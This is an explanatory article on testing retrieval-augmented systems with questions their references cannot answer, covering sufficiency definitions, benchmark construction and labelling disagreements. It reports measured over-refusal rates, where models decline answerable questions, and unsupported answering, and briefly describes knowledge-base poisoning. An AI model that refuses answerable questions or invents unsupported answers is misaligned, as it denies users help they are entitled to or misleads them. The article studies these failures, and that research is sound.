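# Questions whose references hold no answer: how retrieval-augmented systems are tested on them and how they should respond

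## What is a question whose references hold no answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages for a question and a large language model uses them to write the answer. Researchers introduced RAG in 2020, and companies now use it to build chatbots over material that no model saw in training, such as staff handbooks, case files or this week's news. A model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training, stops at some date and leaves out private documents. The retrieved passages are meant to supply the missing information, but sometimes none of them contains the answer and the model still has to respond.

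A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other.
2. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too.
3. A search engine finds the k passages whose vectors lie nearest to the question's vector. Five and ten are common values of k in research.
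4. The system puts those passages into a prompt, together with the question and some instructions.
5. The language model writes an answer and cites the passages it used.

A model's references are the passages it receives along with the question. People use "RAG" for the whole pipeline, so Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) coined "grounded question answering" in *GroUSE* for the last step alone. In their version of this task, the model must work "solely on the content of the references" and put a citation after every statement.

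The search in step 3 returns passages even when none of them is suitable. Elastic, the company behind the widely used search engine Elasticsearch, defines this kind of search as finding the k nearest vectors to a query vector. "Nearest" only compares passages with one another, so every collection has some passages that are nearer than the rest. Elastic warns that the search "always tries to return k nearest neighbors", even ones that are far away in the vector space. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast this with a web cache, which, unlike a semantic search, reports a miss when it does not have the requested page. An operator can set a minimum similarity so that the engine drops distant passages, but this probably does little about a passage that is close to the question in subject but lacks the fact the question asks for.

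The gap is common. In 2024 Park and Lee, in *Toward Robust RALMs*, fetched the top five Wikipedia passages for each question in four standard question sets. For 24% to 35% of the questions, depending on the set, none of the five contained the answer string. That is a rough count, since a passage can word an answer differently, or contain the string without answering anything. More recent work points the same way. In the error analysis of *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026), 149 failures, 74.5% of the total, came from a retriever that found no document with the needed evidence. (That is a share of the failures, not of all questions.)

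The references can lack an answer because no document in the collection has it, or because the search missed a document that does. The model usually cannot tell which happened from the references alone. It can therefore report that the references lack the answer, but it has no basis for saying that no answer exists.

### One question, three sets of references

In an invented example, an employee asks a company's assistant, "How many days of leave do adoptive parents get?" The company's rule is 60 days. The question and the model stay the same throughout, and only the references change.

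- **Answering references.** "Birth parents receive 90 days of paid leave. Adoptive parents receive 60 days."
- **Related references.** "Birth parents receive 90 days of paid leave. Employees should notify their manager eight weeks in advance."
- **Off-topic references.** "Staff parking is on levels 2 and 3. Permits expire every January."

With the answering references, the model can easily answer "60 days" and cite the source. With the related references, it could easily answer "90 days" by mistake, because that is a number of days, concerns leave for new parents, and can be given a genuine citation. An employee who follows the citation will find the 90 days there and may overlook the word "birth". The answer is still wrong, because nothing in those passages would justify it even if the company did give adoptive parents 90 days.

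Test designers have for years deliberately written questions that the reference text can't answer but seems to. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) hired crowdworkers to write questions that a given paragraph could not answer. Each paragraph had to contain a decoy, something of the type the question asked for. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" and the decoy is the Act. For both people and machines, about half of the wrong answers to such questions matched the decoy exactly.

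The parking passages contain no similar decoy. A model that gives a figure for adoption leave after reading them has either made it up or drawn it from parametric knowledge, perhaps of another employer's policy or a national law.

### What "adversarial" means

Test designers often label the cases with related or off-topic references "adversarial". The word suggests an enemy, and here there is none. One clear definition of this usage is in GroUSE, a collection of 144 tests for judge models, which are language models that grade the responses of other models. In GroUSE a situation is adversarial when the documents are "insufficient to provide an answer", and the model should then state explicitly that the material does not answer the question. (How to decide whether documents are sufficient is a harder matter than it looks.)

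Strictly speaking, "adversarial" describes a question together with its references. The question about adoptive parents is adversarial when its references are the parking passages, but would be ordinary if they included the full leave policy. "Adversarial question" is shorthand for the pair.

Muller and colleagues also separate two kinds of adversarial case. They wrote sixteen versions of each of nine questions, varying the references and the answer to be graded. In some versions, the references hold no answer but include related information, facts that bear on the question without settling it, such as the 90 days for birth parents. In others, the references are "completely off-topic". When a response states that it has no answer, adding related information is welcome, but adding unrelated information counts as a failure.

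LoCoMo, a test of memory over very long synthetic conversations, uses the word "adversarial" as GroUSE does. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) describes LoCoMo's adversarial questions as having no answer in the given data. But the word has at least two other meanings in the same literature, and a reader who mixes them up will misread the results.

Park and Lee use "adversarial" for a distracting passage. They generate a passage that resembles the question but does not answer it, and insert it at random among the five passages that the search returned. For the question of who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, the inserted passage is about Jesse Douglas, who received the first Fields Medal. If one of the other passages names the physicist, the model should ignore the distraction and answer. In the leave example, the full policy would be joined by a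 passage about sabbaticals, and the right response would still be 60 days. Park and Lee use "unanswerable" for what GroUSE calls adversarial, and "adversarial-unanswerable" when a distracting passage is also present.

In computer security the word does imply an attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attacks in which a third party manipulates the resources a model reads. One is "knowledge base poisoning", which means planting documents in a RAG system's collection to steer its output. If someone slipped a forged page into the handbook saying that adoptive parents get 200 days, the references would then hold an answer, but a false one.

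Detecting a planted falsehood takes a different skill from noticing a missing answer, and researchers disagree about how a system should respond to planted falsehoods. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests both skills. In its "missing" condition, none of the passages contains the answer. In its "misleading" condition, the experimenters replace the correct answer in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one. The model should decline in both. GroUSE, by contrast, requires the model to stay faithful to its sources even where they contradict what it learned in training, and some of its tests give full marks to answers that correctly quote absurd references. By that standard, "200 days" would be a good answer. Expecting the model to decline seems harder to satisfy for something like a leave policy, because nothing on the forged page shows that it is false and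 the model knows nothing else about the company. A missing answer is a fairer test because the model is given everything it needs to notice the gap.

### Calibrated responses and calibrated percentages

A good response to an adversarial question is calibrated, meaning it claims exactly as much as the evidence supports. Given the related references, the answer "90 days" claims too much. So does "the company offers no adoption leave", because two handbook sentences that don't mention a benefit are no evidence that it doesn't exist. "I found nothing about parental leave" claims too little, because the references include the rule for birth parents. A calibrated response would be something like "these passages give 90 days for birth parents but no figure for adoptive parents".

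Machine learning researchers more often use "calibration" for a property of numbers. In the set-up of *NOVA* (2026), a model gives an answer together with a confidence between 0% and 100%, and it is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort N answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average accuracy and the average confidence, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

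ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th bin. If 100 answers each have a stated confidence of 80% and 60 of them are correct, the gap in that bin is 20 percentage points.

A system can score perfectly on this measure and still respond badly. Suppose a hundred companies' handbooks give only the birth-parent rule, and a model replies "90 days, 30% confident" to one employee at each. If 30 of the companies do give adoptive parents 90 days, the calibration error is zero. But all hundred employees have received a figure that their employer's passages do not support, and they cannot tell from the 30% why it is doubtful.

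The two properties suffer from the same cause. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that numerical calibration gets worse when the model reads ten passages and none holds the answer, but improves sharply when one of them does. So the model's stated confidence is least reliable when no passage holds the answer, which is when a user would most want to rely on it.

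(GroUSE adds yet another meaning. There a judge model is well calibrated if it gives the expected grades to answers of known quality.)

### The two opposite errors

A system can make two kinds of error. It can answer without support, as with "90 days", or it can abstain when the passages contain the answer, which is called over-refusal. To abstain is to report that the answer is not available and supply none. In the leave example, a system over-refuses if it tells the employee that the passages give no figure when they include the sentence about 60 days. Muller and colleagues list both errors among seven ways in which grounded question answering fails.

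A program can easily avoid one error by making the other. If it replies "the references do not answer this question" to everything, it will never give an unsupported answer. It will handle two of the three leave cases correctly, and it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of adversarial questions. A test therefore needs answerable questions as well. In the test set built by Rajpurkar and colleagues, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions had no answer in the paragraph, so a program that always abstained scored 48.9 out of 100. The best system they tried scored 66.3, and people scored 89.5.

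In practice, models lean toward either answering or declining, and a test that measures only one kind of error hides this. On one of Park and Lee's question sets, the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma recognized 52.41% of the unanswerable questions, while Meta's Llama 2, at the same size, recognized only 2.8%. But Gemma also replied "unanswerable" to 28.59% of the questions that did have an answer in the passages, against 0.7% for Llama 2, so some of its lead came from declining more often in general.

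Chen and colleagues found a similar result in 2026 with twelve fairly small models. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, then gave it 300 cases with sufficient evidence and 300 without. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B answered 40.0% and 40.7% of the insufficient cases, but they refused 18.3% and 27.0% of the sufficient ones. Testing them only on the insufficient cases would not have shown this difference.

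It also helps to use the same questions for the answerable and unanswerable cases. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tests every question under matched conditions, each with five passages. In one condition, all five are supporting passages. In another, three are supporting passages, and the retriever ranked the other two highly even though they lack the answer. In a third, all five are highly ranked passages that lack the answer. Because the question's wording stays the same, a model cannot use it to guess whether to answer and has to look at the references.

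## When do references count as holding an answer?

A search engine ranks passages by relevance, or how closely each matches the subject of the question. A test designer needs to know whether the passages are sufficient, meaning that the answer follows from them.

Search researchers use relevance scales that distinguish passages related to a query from passages that answer it. *UMBRELA* (2024) describes a program in which a language model grades passages on the four-point scale of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query and 1 if it "seems related to the query but does not answer it". It gets 2 if it has some answer, perhaps an unclear or buried one, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer. In the leave example, the parking passages would get 0 and the rule for birth parents would get 1. Five passages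 graded 1 are all relevant, but the model may still have nothing to answer from.

The individual grades don't show whether the passages are sufficient either. Suppose one passage says "Birth parents receive 90 days of leave" and another says "Adoption leave is two-thirds as long as birth-parent leave". Neither passage alone gives the length of adoption leave, but together they show that it is 60 days. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) therefore treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages. A program that scores passages one at a time can't detect a missing link or a conflict between two of them.

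### A definition and an automatic rater

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest thing to a standard definition. A question Q with references C has sufficient context if and only if some A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of thing, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place.

Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, so it works on live questions as well as in tests. But references with a wrong answer can therefore count as sufficient.

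A loose reading of the definition might even accept "90 days" from the related references, since that is a number of days. The phrase "given the information in C" has to be read as excluding this. Joren and colleagues also give a stricter informal version that requires the references to contain everything needed for a definitive answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory references are insufficient.

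Their examples show that they want a strict standard. If a passage says that Bob's mother was born in New York, a reader is not allowed to conclude that Bob was born there too. If it says that Ali lives in Paris, the reader still can't tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would establish that the country is France.

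References are sufficient for an ambiguous question if they distinguish its possible meanings and answer it. A handbook that gives adoptive parents 60 days of leave in one office and 45 in another is sufficient for the leave question, because a response can give both figures and say where each applies. If the handbook lists both figures without explaining the difference, it is insufficient.

To label questions in bulk, Joren and colleagues gave these instructions to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

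1. Read the question and the references, and assume that someone asked the question on a stated date.
2. List the smaller questions a reader would have to settle, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic.
3. Answer each of them.
4. Write an explanation, then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

In the prompt's one worked example, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The references name the publisher as the British Railways Board and state elsewhere that the Board operated from 1963 to 2001. The answer is 2001 and the label is 1.

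On 115 hand-labelled cases, the rater agreed with the human label 93.0% of the time with the worked example and 87.0% without it. Checking only whether the known correct answer appears in the references, as Park and Lee did, matched the human label in 80.9% of cases.

The 93% may not hold for harder material. The rater labelled 55.4% of a sample from MuSiQue as insufficient, although the sample came from the part of that question set meant to be answerable. MuSiQue questions need two to four linked facts. None of the 115 hand-labelled cases came from MuSiQue, so it is unclear how many of the "insufficient" labels are the rater's mistakes.

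Chen and colleagues later gave the same instructions to a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They tested it on pairs of cases, one sufficient and one insufficient, built from the same material. The model scored 0.784, where 0.5 is chance. It gave both cases in a pair the same label 26% to 57% of the time, depending on the question set.

### Three ways to fall short

Chen and colleagues argue that sufficiency depends on the question and the passages alone, whichever model will read them. Their example is the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" One passage says that Bong Joon-ho directed the film and another says that Bong was born in 1969. Together these are sufficient. They describe three ways in which evidence falls short, and small changes to the example illustrate each:

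- **A part of the question is uncovered.** Replace the passage about Bong's birth with one about an award that *Parasite* won in 2019. The references still identify the director but no longer give a birth year. The only year left is 2019, which a careless model might pick.
- **The passages are on topic but answerless.** Keep both original passages and ask where the director was born. Both bear on the director, and neither gives a place.
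- **The facts are spread over several passages and one is missing.** Keep only the passage about Bong's birth. The correct year is there, but nothing connects Bong to *Parasite*.

A single case can fit more than one category. The last variant is probably the easiest to mislabel. A search for "1969" would find a match, and a person who already knows who directed *Parasite* might not notice that the references never name the director.

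### Hard cases

That person's mistake raises a general problem. Readers need some outside knowledge to understand a passage, so a labeller has to decide how much to allow.

References can hold an answer even if the reader must do arithmetic to get it. "Two-thirds of 90 days" is sufficient for "60 days", and the instructions tell raters to do such calculations. Cases that depend on common knowledge are harder to judge, and Joren and colleagues are not entirely consistent about them. They let a reader use the fact that no train runs from Texas to France, but they list as insufficient a case in which the reader must infer that a video game called *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, which most people would infer without thinking.

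A workable rule is to count references as holding an answer if the reader needs to add only knowledge that nearly everyone has and that does not vary from case to case. Under this rule, "adoptive parents receive twelve weeks" does not answer a question about how many days of leave they get, because an employer may count working days (60) or calendar days (84). A lenient labeller could reasonably disagree, because "twelve weeks" is a useful reply.

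Now suppose the employee asks, "How many days of leave do adoptive parents get, and who approves it?" The references give the 60 days but don't name an approver. Chen and colleagues require enough information for a complete answer, so these references are insufficient. That seems right, but the parking passages get the same label, even though here the employee could get half of what they wanted. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a test built from human-written conversations, handles such questions better by adding a third label, "partially answerable".

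References can also contain the right fact at the wrong level of detail. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn answerable questions into unanswerable ones. One of its examples asks for a city's average income when the references give only two people's salaries. The equivalent in the leave example would be "Two colleagues in sales each took 60 days when they adopted". The number happens to be correct, but two cases don't establish what the company allows, so the references are insufficient.

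A range such as "each type of family leave, including adoption leave, lasts between 30 and 90 days" is also insufficient, because it doesn't give a single figure. But it would be sufficient if the employee had asked whether adoptive parents get at least three weeks. Whether a reference is sufficient depends on how precise an answer the question requires.

Whether an old figure is sufficient depends on the date the question asks about. "In 2019, adoptive parents received 45 days" is sufficient for a question about 2019 but not for one about today, since employers change their leave policies. This is presumably why the rater's prompt includes a date. The age of the passage wouldn't matter for a birth year, which doesn't change. Labellers should probably treat an undated handbook page as current unless something in the references suggests otherwise, because almost nothing would be sufficient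 if they required proof that every page was up to date.

Some questions rest on a false assumption that the references correct. An employee asks, "Which form does the adoption committee need?", and the handbook says, "No committee reviews adoption leave. Employees apply to their manager." There is no form to name, so on a strict reading the references hold no answer, but they still support a complete and helpful response.

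Researchers handle these cases differently. Muhamed and colleagues expect a model to refuse and identify the false premise, for instance when a question asks about a company's non-existent "Mars division". Joren and colleagues left false-premise questions out of their analysis. The best solution is a separate label, because a test that labels the case "no answer" may penalise a model for correctly saying that there is no committee. If the handbook never mentioned a committee, saying there is none would be premise denial, which means asserting without support that something named in the question does not exist.

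Finally, the references may state something false or absurd, such as "Adoptive parents receive 6,000 days of leave". The figure is surely a typing error, but the references are still sufficient because the definition allows for wrong answers. To exclude false references, a designer would have to know the truth in every case, so it is cleaner to use a separate label for whether the references are true.

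In *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) go further and argue that relevant context should always take priority over a model's parametric knowledge, because the world keeps changing. That is a reasonable default for a leave policy, but if the figure is 6,000 days, a good response would quote it and add that it looks like a mistake.

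### Where labellers disagree

People can usually agree on whether evidence has a gap, but they agree less often on the type of gap. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026), two annotators judged 250 scientific claims, each with evidence chosen to be related but insufficient. They gave the same main label (such as supported, contradicted or insufficient) 94.4% of the time, but when both chose insufficient, they agreed on the type of insufficiency only 54.9% of the time. A score broken down by type of gap is therefore likely to be less reliable than an overall score.

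Much of the difficulty comes from partial support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the related task of deciding whether a cited passage gives a sentence full, partial or no support. Their labels matched in 56% of 6,742 cases, and they disagreed mainly over partial support. Another person who re-examined a sample of the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge. Thakur and colleagues also found human judges choosing "full support" for passages that offered none, and suspect that these judges were relying on what they remembered about the topic.

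Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, saw the same pattern when two judge models labelled 4,290 sets of passages as sufficient, partial or insufficient. The models' agreement was 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.74 when the researchers left out the partial cases.

Judgments can still differ when there are only two choices. *SkillPager* (2026) reports a test in which a judge model labeled excerpts from a set of instructions as enough or not enough for a task. Its labels matched human labels in 82.29% of 96 cases. The researchers had chosen the cases to include many close calls.

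These disagreements and mistakes affect scores. In the study of scientific claims, 10.8% of the evidence sets chosen to be insufficient turned out to support or contradict the claim. If the same share of a test's "unanswerable" questions had an answer in the references, a system that handled every question correctly would score 89.2% on them, while a program that always declined would score 100%.

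The errors can be much larger when designers rely on relevance judgments. Many question sets list the passages that their makers judged relevant to each question, and some designers call a set of references insufficient if it contains none of those passages. Kochergin and Konovalov tested this shortcut on conversational questions with four search methods. A judge model found the answer in 28% of the supposedly insufficient sets from the weakest method and 72% of those from the strongest. The rate was higher for the strongest method because a better search finds more good passages that nobody listed.

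One question was why glucose meters detect glucose but no other sugars. The search returned a passage that fully answered it, explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to D-glucose. But the makers had listed a different document containing the same text, so the shortcut labelled the references insufficient and would have marked a correct answer wrong and a refusal right.

The treatment of partial sets also affects how much the shortcut and the judge model disagree. When partial sets counted as sufficient, the shortcut labelled 3.8 times as many sets insufficient as the judge model did with the strongest search method. When they counted as insufficient, the ratio was at most 1.3 with any search method. Kochergin and Konovalov then made 258 comparisons of the kind a study of abstention might report, such as which of two models declines more often. Replacing the shortcut's labels with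 the judge model's changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them.

One remedy is to keep only the cases on which every labeller agrees. Muhamed and colleagues required unanimous approval from several models, but a human expert still rejected about 7% of a sample from one of their two tests and 12% from the other. The filter also tends to remove borderline cases like the ones above, so a high score on the remaining questions is weak evidence that a system handles borderline cases well.

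## How are the test cases built, and how can they go wrong?

A test designer needs to be sure that the references lack the answer. Designers may write a new question for existing passages, alter the passages, or ask about facts too recent for the document collection to contain. The method determines whether the references are related to the question or off-topic. It can also leave patterns in the test cases that let a model decline at the right times without judging whether the passages answer the question.

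### Changing the question

SQuAD 2.0, a question set that Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2018, is the classic source of near-miss questions. Crowdworkers wrote its unanswerable questions about specific paragraphs, so the references are related to the questions. For example, a worker who had read the leave rule for birth parents might have written "How many days of leave do adoptive parents get?" Programs had often generated earlier unanswerable questions, and Chen and colleagues explain that SQuAD 2.0 used human writers because program-made questions can be easy to recognize as unanswerable.

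An easier method is to keep the passages and swap in a question someone wrote for other passages. The leave policy is off-topic for "When do parking permits expire?" but related to "How many days of leave do grandparents get?" Random swaps will nearly always produce off-topic references.

Language models can write near misses too. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read passages from Wikipedia articles created after July 2026. For each passage, it wrote one answerable question and up to two related questions that the passage could not answer. One technique was to replace a name in the question with one the passage never mentions. In the leave example, the model might take a passage about adoptive parents and ask about foster parents.

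### Changing the references

The other option is to keep the question and remove its answer from the references. The designer can delete the sentence "Adoptive parents receive 60 days" and leave the rule for birth parents. The designer has to delete every copy of the fact, which may also appear elsewhere, such as in a summary for new employees. NeoQA, a question set about invented news events, removes every article that contains a fact needed to answer the question.

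With substitution, the designer replaces the deleted passage with another, so the number of passages stays the same. The related references in the leave example use substitution, with a sentence about notifying a manager replacing the one about adoptive parents. Chen and colleagues did this with HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two passages. They removed one needed passage and made two versions of each unanswerable case. In one version, the replacement came from a different question's passages. In the other, it also had to share a word with the removed passage's title, just as a passage on sabbatical leave shares the word "leave" with one on adoption leave.

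Both methods usually give related references, because the remaining passages are still on the subject. If only one passage was on the subject, removing it leaves off-topic references.

When a question needs several facts, the designer can choose which to remove. If the handbook gives the 60 days only indirectly, as two-thirds of the 90 days for birth parents, removing either the fraction or the 90 days makes the question unanswerable. MuSiQue chooses one step in such a chain and requires that its answer appear in none of the 20 passages. The final answer may still appear in them by coincidence. In 1,796 of the 8,000 MuSiQue pairs that Chen and colleagues used, the answer's text occurs in both the sufficient and the insufficient references, so searching for it would not tell the two apart.

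### Introducing a flaw into an answerable case

RefusalBench, the test by Muhamed and colleagues, starts from questions that models can answer and introduces a specific flaw into the question or the passages. There are 176 written strategies for doing this, in six groups. Applied to the leave example, the six kinds of flaw might look like this:

| Kind of flaw | Possible version in the leave example |
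|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Adoptive parents get "the standard allowance", and the handbook has two standard allowances |
| Contradiction | One passage gives 60 days and another gives 45 |
| Missing information | The sentence with the 60 days is gone |
| False premise | The question asks how many days the "adoption bonus" adds, and the handbook says there is no such bonus |
| Wrong level of detail | The passages give only the leave that two colleagues took |
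| Request for an opinion | The question asks whether 60 days is generous |

All six keep the references on the subject, but only some involve a missing fact. With the contradiction, for example, the references give conflicting answers.

Each flaw comes in three intensities. A competent model should answer despite a low-intensity flaw but decline when the intensity is medium or high. For the contradiction, a low-intensity version might give 45 days on a page dated 2019 and 60 days on the current page. A medium version would leave both pages undated. The low-intensity cases identify models that decline over minor flaws, even when the question can still be answered.

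Muhamed and colleagues built two tests, each from 100 answerable questions. Four language models each wrote flawed versions, and all four judged every version against seven criteria, including whether the flaw matched the chosen strategy and intensity. A case entered the test only if all four approved it. On the simpler test, which uses a single document per question, the models approved on average 91.0% of their own cases and 82.1% of other models' cases, so letting each model check its own work would have been too lenient.

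The strict filter leaves the tests with uneven numbers of each kind of case. The models easily wrote contradictions and false premises but had trouble writing convincing cases of ambiguity and missing information. In the multi-document test, 527 of the 1,506 cases have a false premise and only 208 have missing information. The overall score on that test is therefore a poor guide to how a system handles missing information, and the separate score for those cases is more useful.

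### Asking about facts that the documents don't contain

The methods described so far produce a question together with its references. Some designers instead write questions that can't be answered from an entire document collection, and let the system under test fetch its own references.

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a program that does this for any collection. It produces six kinds of request that a system should not simply fulfil. Five are unsuitable for reasons other than a missing fact: they are underspecified, rest on a false assumption, make no sense, ask a text-only system for something like a photo, or are unsafe. The sixth kind, "out-of-database", is about a subject the collection covers, but the collection doesn't contain the answer.

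To write an out-of-database question for the company handbook, the program might extract the phrase "parental leave" and search recent news for it. If it finds an article about a new national law, a language model could use the article to write a question about how many days the law guarantees to adoptive parents, along with the answer. The program then searches the handbook with that question, and a model checks whether any of the returned passages answers it. If none does, the question goes into the test. Its references will usually be related to its topic, because the question was based on a phrase from the handbook.

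Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, objected that such questions are too simple and that models may already have learned the answers. Their own questions, called CRUMQs, combine facts from two to six passages, at least one of which comes from a recent outside article. Some of the questions are only partially unanswerable. For example, answering "Does the company give birth parents more leave than the new law guarantees to adoptive parents?" requires the 90 days from the handbook and a figure that appears only in the news article. The references hold half of what the model needs, which may lead it to guess the rest.

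Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, use dates to establish that a fact is missing. Their source is the wiki for the video game *Minecraft*, which gains new items regularly. The system under test can search only the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, which had 2,642 pages. The unanswerable questions come from 170 pages created after that date. The steps are:

1. A language model reads three random passages from the old wiki and writes a short scenario about a player.
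2. A program searches the new pages for passages similar to the scenario and picks one at random from the five best matches.
3. The language model lists up to six facts that are in this passage but not in the three most similar old passages. The program picks one of these facts at random.
4. The model writes a question that has this fact as its answer, and the program adds the question to the end of the scenario.
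5. A different language model checks that the old wiki doesn't contain the answer.

In one of the resulting questions, a player riding a horse asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the old pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. The answerable questions come from nearly the same steps but use facts from the old wiki, so the two kinds are similar in style. There are 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones.

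In the leave example, the designer would freeze the handbook before the company introduces adoption leave. The scenario might be "My partner and I are expecting a child in May, and I told my manager eight weeks ahead", followed by the question about adoptive parents. This scenario steers the search towards the old pages on birth-parent leave. In DeclineCraft, the search returned at least one of the passages the scenario was based on for 71.3% of the unanswerable questions. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, all ten models they tried declined more often, so a test with the questions alone would have been easier.

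### Passing the test without judging sufficiency

The leave example has a weakness, because a program could handle all three cases perfectly without understanding anything about leave. The main words of the question are "days", "leave", "adoptive" and "parents". The answering references contain all four, the related references contain all but "adoptive", and the parking references contain none. The program would only have to check for the four words and answer when it finds them all.

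Chen and colleagues call such a feature a cue, and they measured how far various cues go in existing tests. They paired sufficient cases with insufficient ones built from the same material, and let each cue assign a number to every case. The score is the share of pairs in which the sufficient case gets the higher number, with ties counting half:

PA = (1 / |P|) × Σ [ 1(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · 1(s⁺ = s⁻) ]

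Here P is the set of pairs, s⁺ and s⁻ are the numbers for the sufficient and insufficient cases, and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A coin flip scores 0.5, and a perfect cue scores 1.

On SQuAD 2.0, the share of a question's words that appear in the passage scored 0.993 at identifying unanswerable questions when those questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when they were near misses written by people. A test made of unrelated questions can therefore measure little besides word matching.

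Chen and colleagues then examined six question sets for four cues. The first is the number of passages. The next two come from simple programs that learned to predict the label, one from the question alone and the other from the passages alone. The fourth is the lowest share of the question's words found in any one passage, with rare words given more weight.

| Question set | How the insufficient case differs | Number of passages | Question alone | Passages alone | Lowest word match |
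|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Near-miss question by a person | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| New Wikipedia articles | Near-miss question by a model | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.939 |
| HotpotQA | Substituted passage | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.763 | 0.941 |
| MuSiQue | Substituted passage | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.759 | 0.524 |
| NeoQA | Deleted passages | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.489 |
| IIRC | Question and passages may both differ | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.839 | 0.248 |

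IIRC, a set of questions about incomplete texts, has the most obvious problem. The sufficient case usually has more passages, so a program that only counts passages would score 0.891. A program could also score 0.752 by reversing the word-matching rule, so that rule's low score doesn't show that the set is sound. Deletion generally risks revealing the label through size, because it shrinks the evidence. NeoQA largely avoids this risk because its sets range from one passage to 120, so the count is a weak guide to the label.

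Replacing the removed passage keeps the number of passages the same, but the replacement can look out of place. In HotpotQA, the removed passage typically contained 44.8% of the question's weighted words, and its replacement only 4.6%. MuSiQue chose distractors that match parts of the question, and word matching is close to useless there. But the program that saw only the passages still scored about 0.76 on both sets. Since it never saw the question, it must have detected some other difference between the original and inserted passages.

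The near misses written by gpt-oss-120b are far easier to detect by word matching than the ones people wrote for SQuAD 2.0, probably because the model made them by replacing a name. If "foster parents" appears in the question but not in the passage, a program can detect the missing words. People are more likely to write questions whose words all appear in the passage but are related differently there.

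These cues are hard to remove completely. Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both cases in each HotpotQA pair, so that one of the added passages usually had the lowest word match in both. This reduced the word-matching score from 0.941 to 0.510, but the program that saw only the passages still scored 0.743. They also shuffled the passages so that the replacement's position would not give it away. For the Wikipedia questions, they ran three rounds of filtering, each time discarding the 8% of groups whose labels were easiest to guess from the question's wording. Using the question alone still gave a score of 0.656.

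Questions about recent facts tend to sound recent, which is another cue that they may be unanswerable. Thakur and colleagues discarded questions containing words like "new" or "recently", or a month or year. They also compared three language models as question writers and chose the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording.

When a question needs several facts, a model can take another shortcut by finding the answer without connecting them. Liu and colleagues used a probe to estimate how much of a model's score could come from this shortcut. The estimate was up to 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG, an earlier set of questions about news, and up to 23.6% on CRUMQs.

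A model can also pass because its training data included the test cases. Muhamed and colleagues argue that designers should generate new cases for each evaluation, and they give a bound on the error. With m fresh, independent cases, the chance that a measured score misses the true one by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). About 740 cases are enough to put the measured score within 5 percentage points of the true one at least 95% of the time. For a fixed test of n cases, the bound is 2·exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²), where Δ is how far the quantity of interest has drifted from what the test first measured. Once Δ reaches ε, the bound gives no guarantee, however many cases the test has.

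This is a good argument against relying on an old test, but new cases will probably contain the same giveaways if the same language model writes them with the same instructions. The RefusalBench cases are also not fully independent, because each test derives about 1,500 of them from 100 questions.

### "Unanswerable" questions that have an answer

The opposite fault is labeling a question unanswerable when the references do contain the answer. This is hard to rule out when the references are a whole document collection, because nobody can read all of it. UAEval4RAG and CRUMQs search the collection with the question and check only the passages that come back (ten for CRUMQs). An answer in the eleventh passage would go unnoticed, and a system with a better search engine might find it. UAEval4RAG also checks the passages one at a time, so it would miss an answer that depends on combining two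 of them, such as the 90 days and the two-thirds rule.

UAEval4RAG reports that three of its researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two collections and found that 92% fitted their category. This is reassuring about the requests in general, but the figure covers all six kinds together, and the review doesn't amount to a search of the collection for missed answers.

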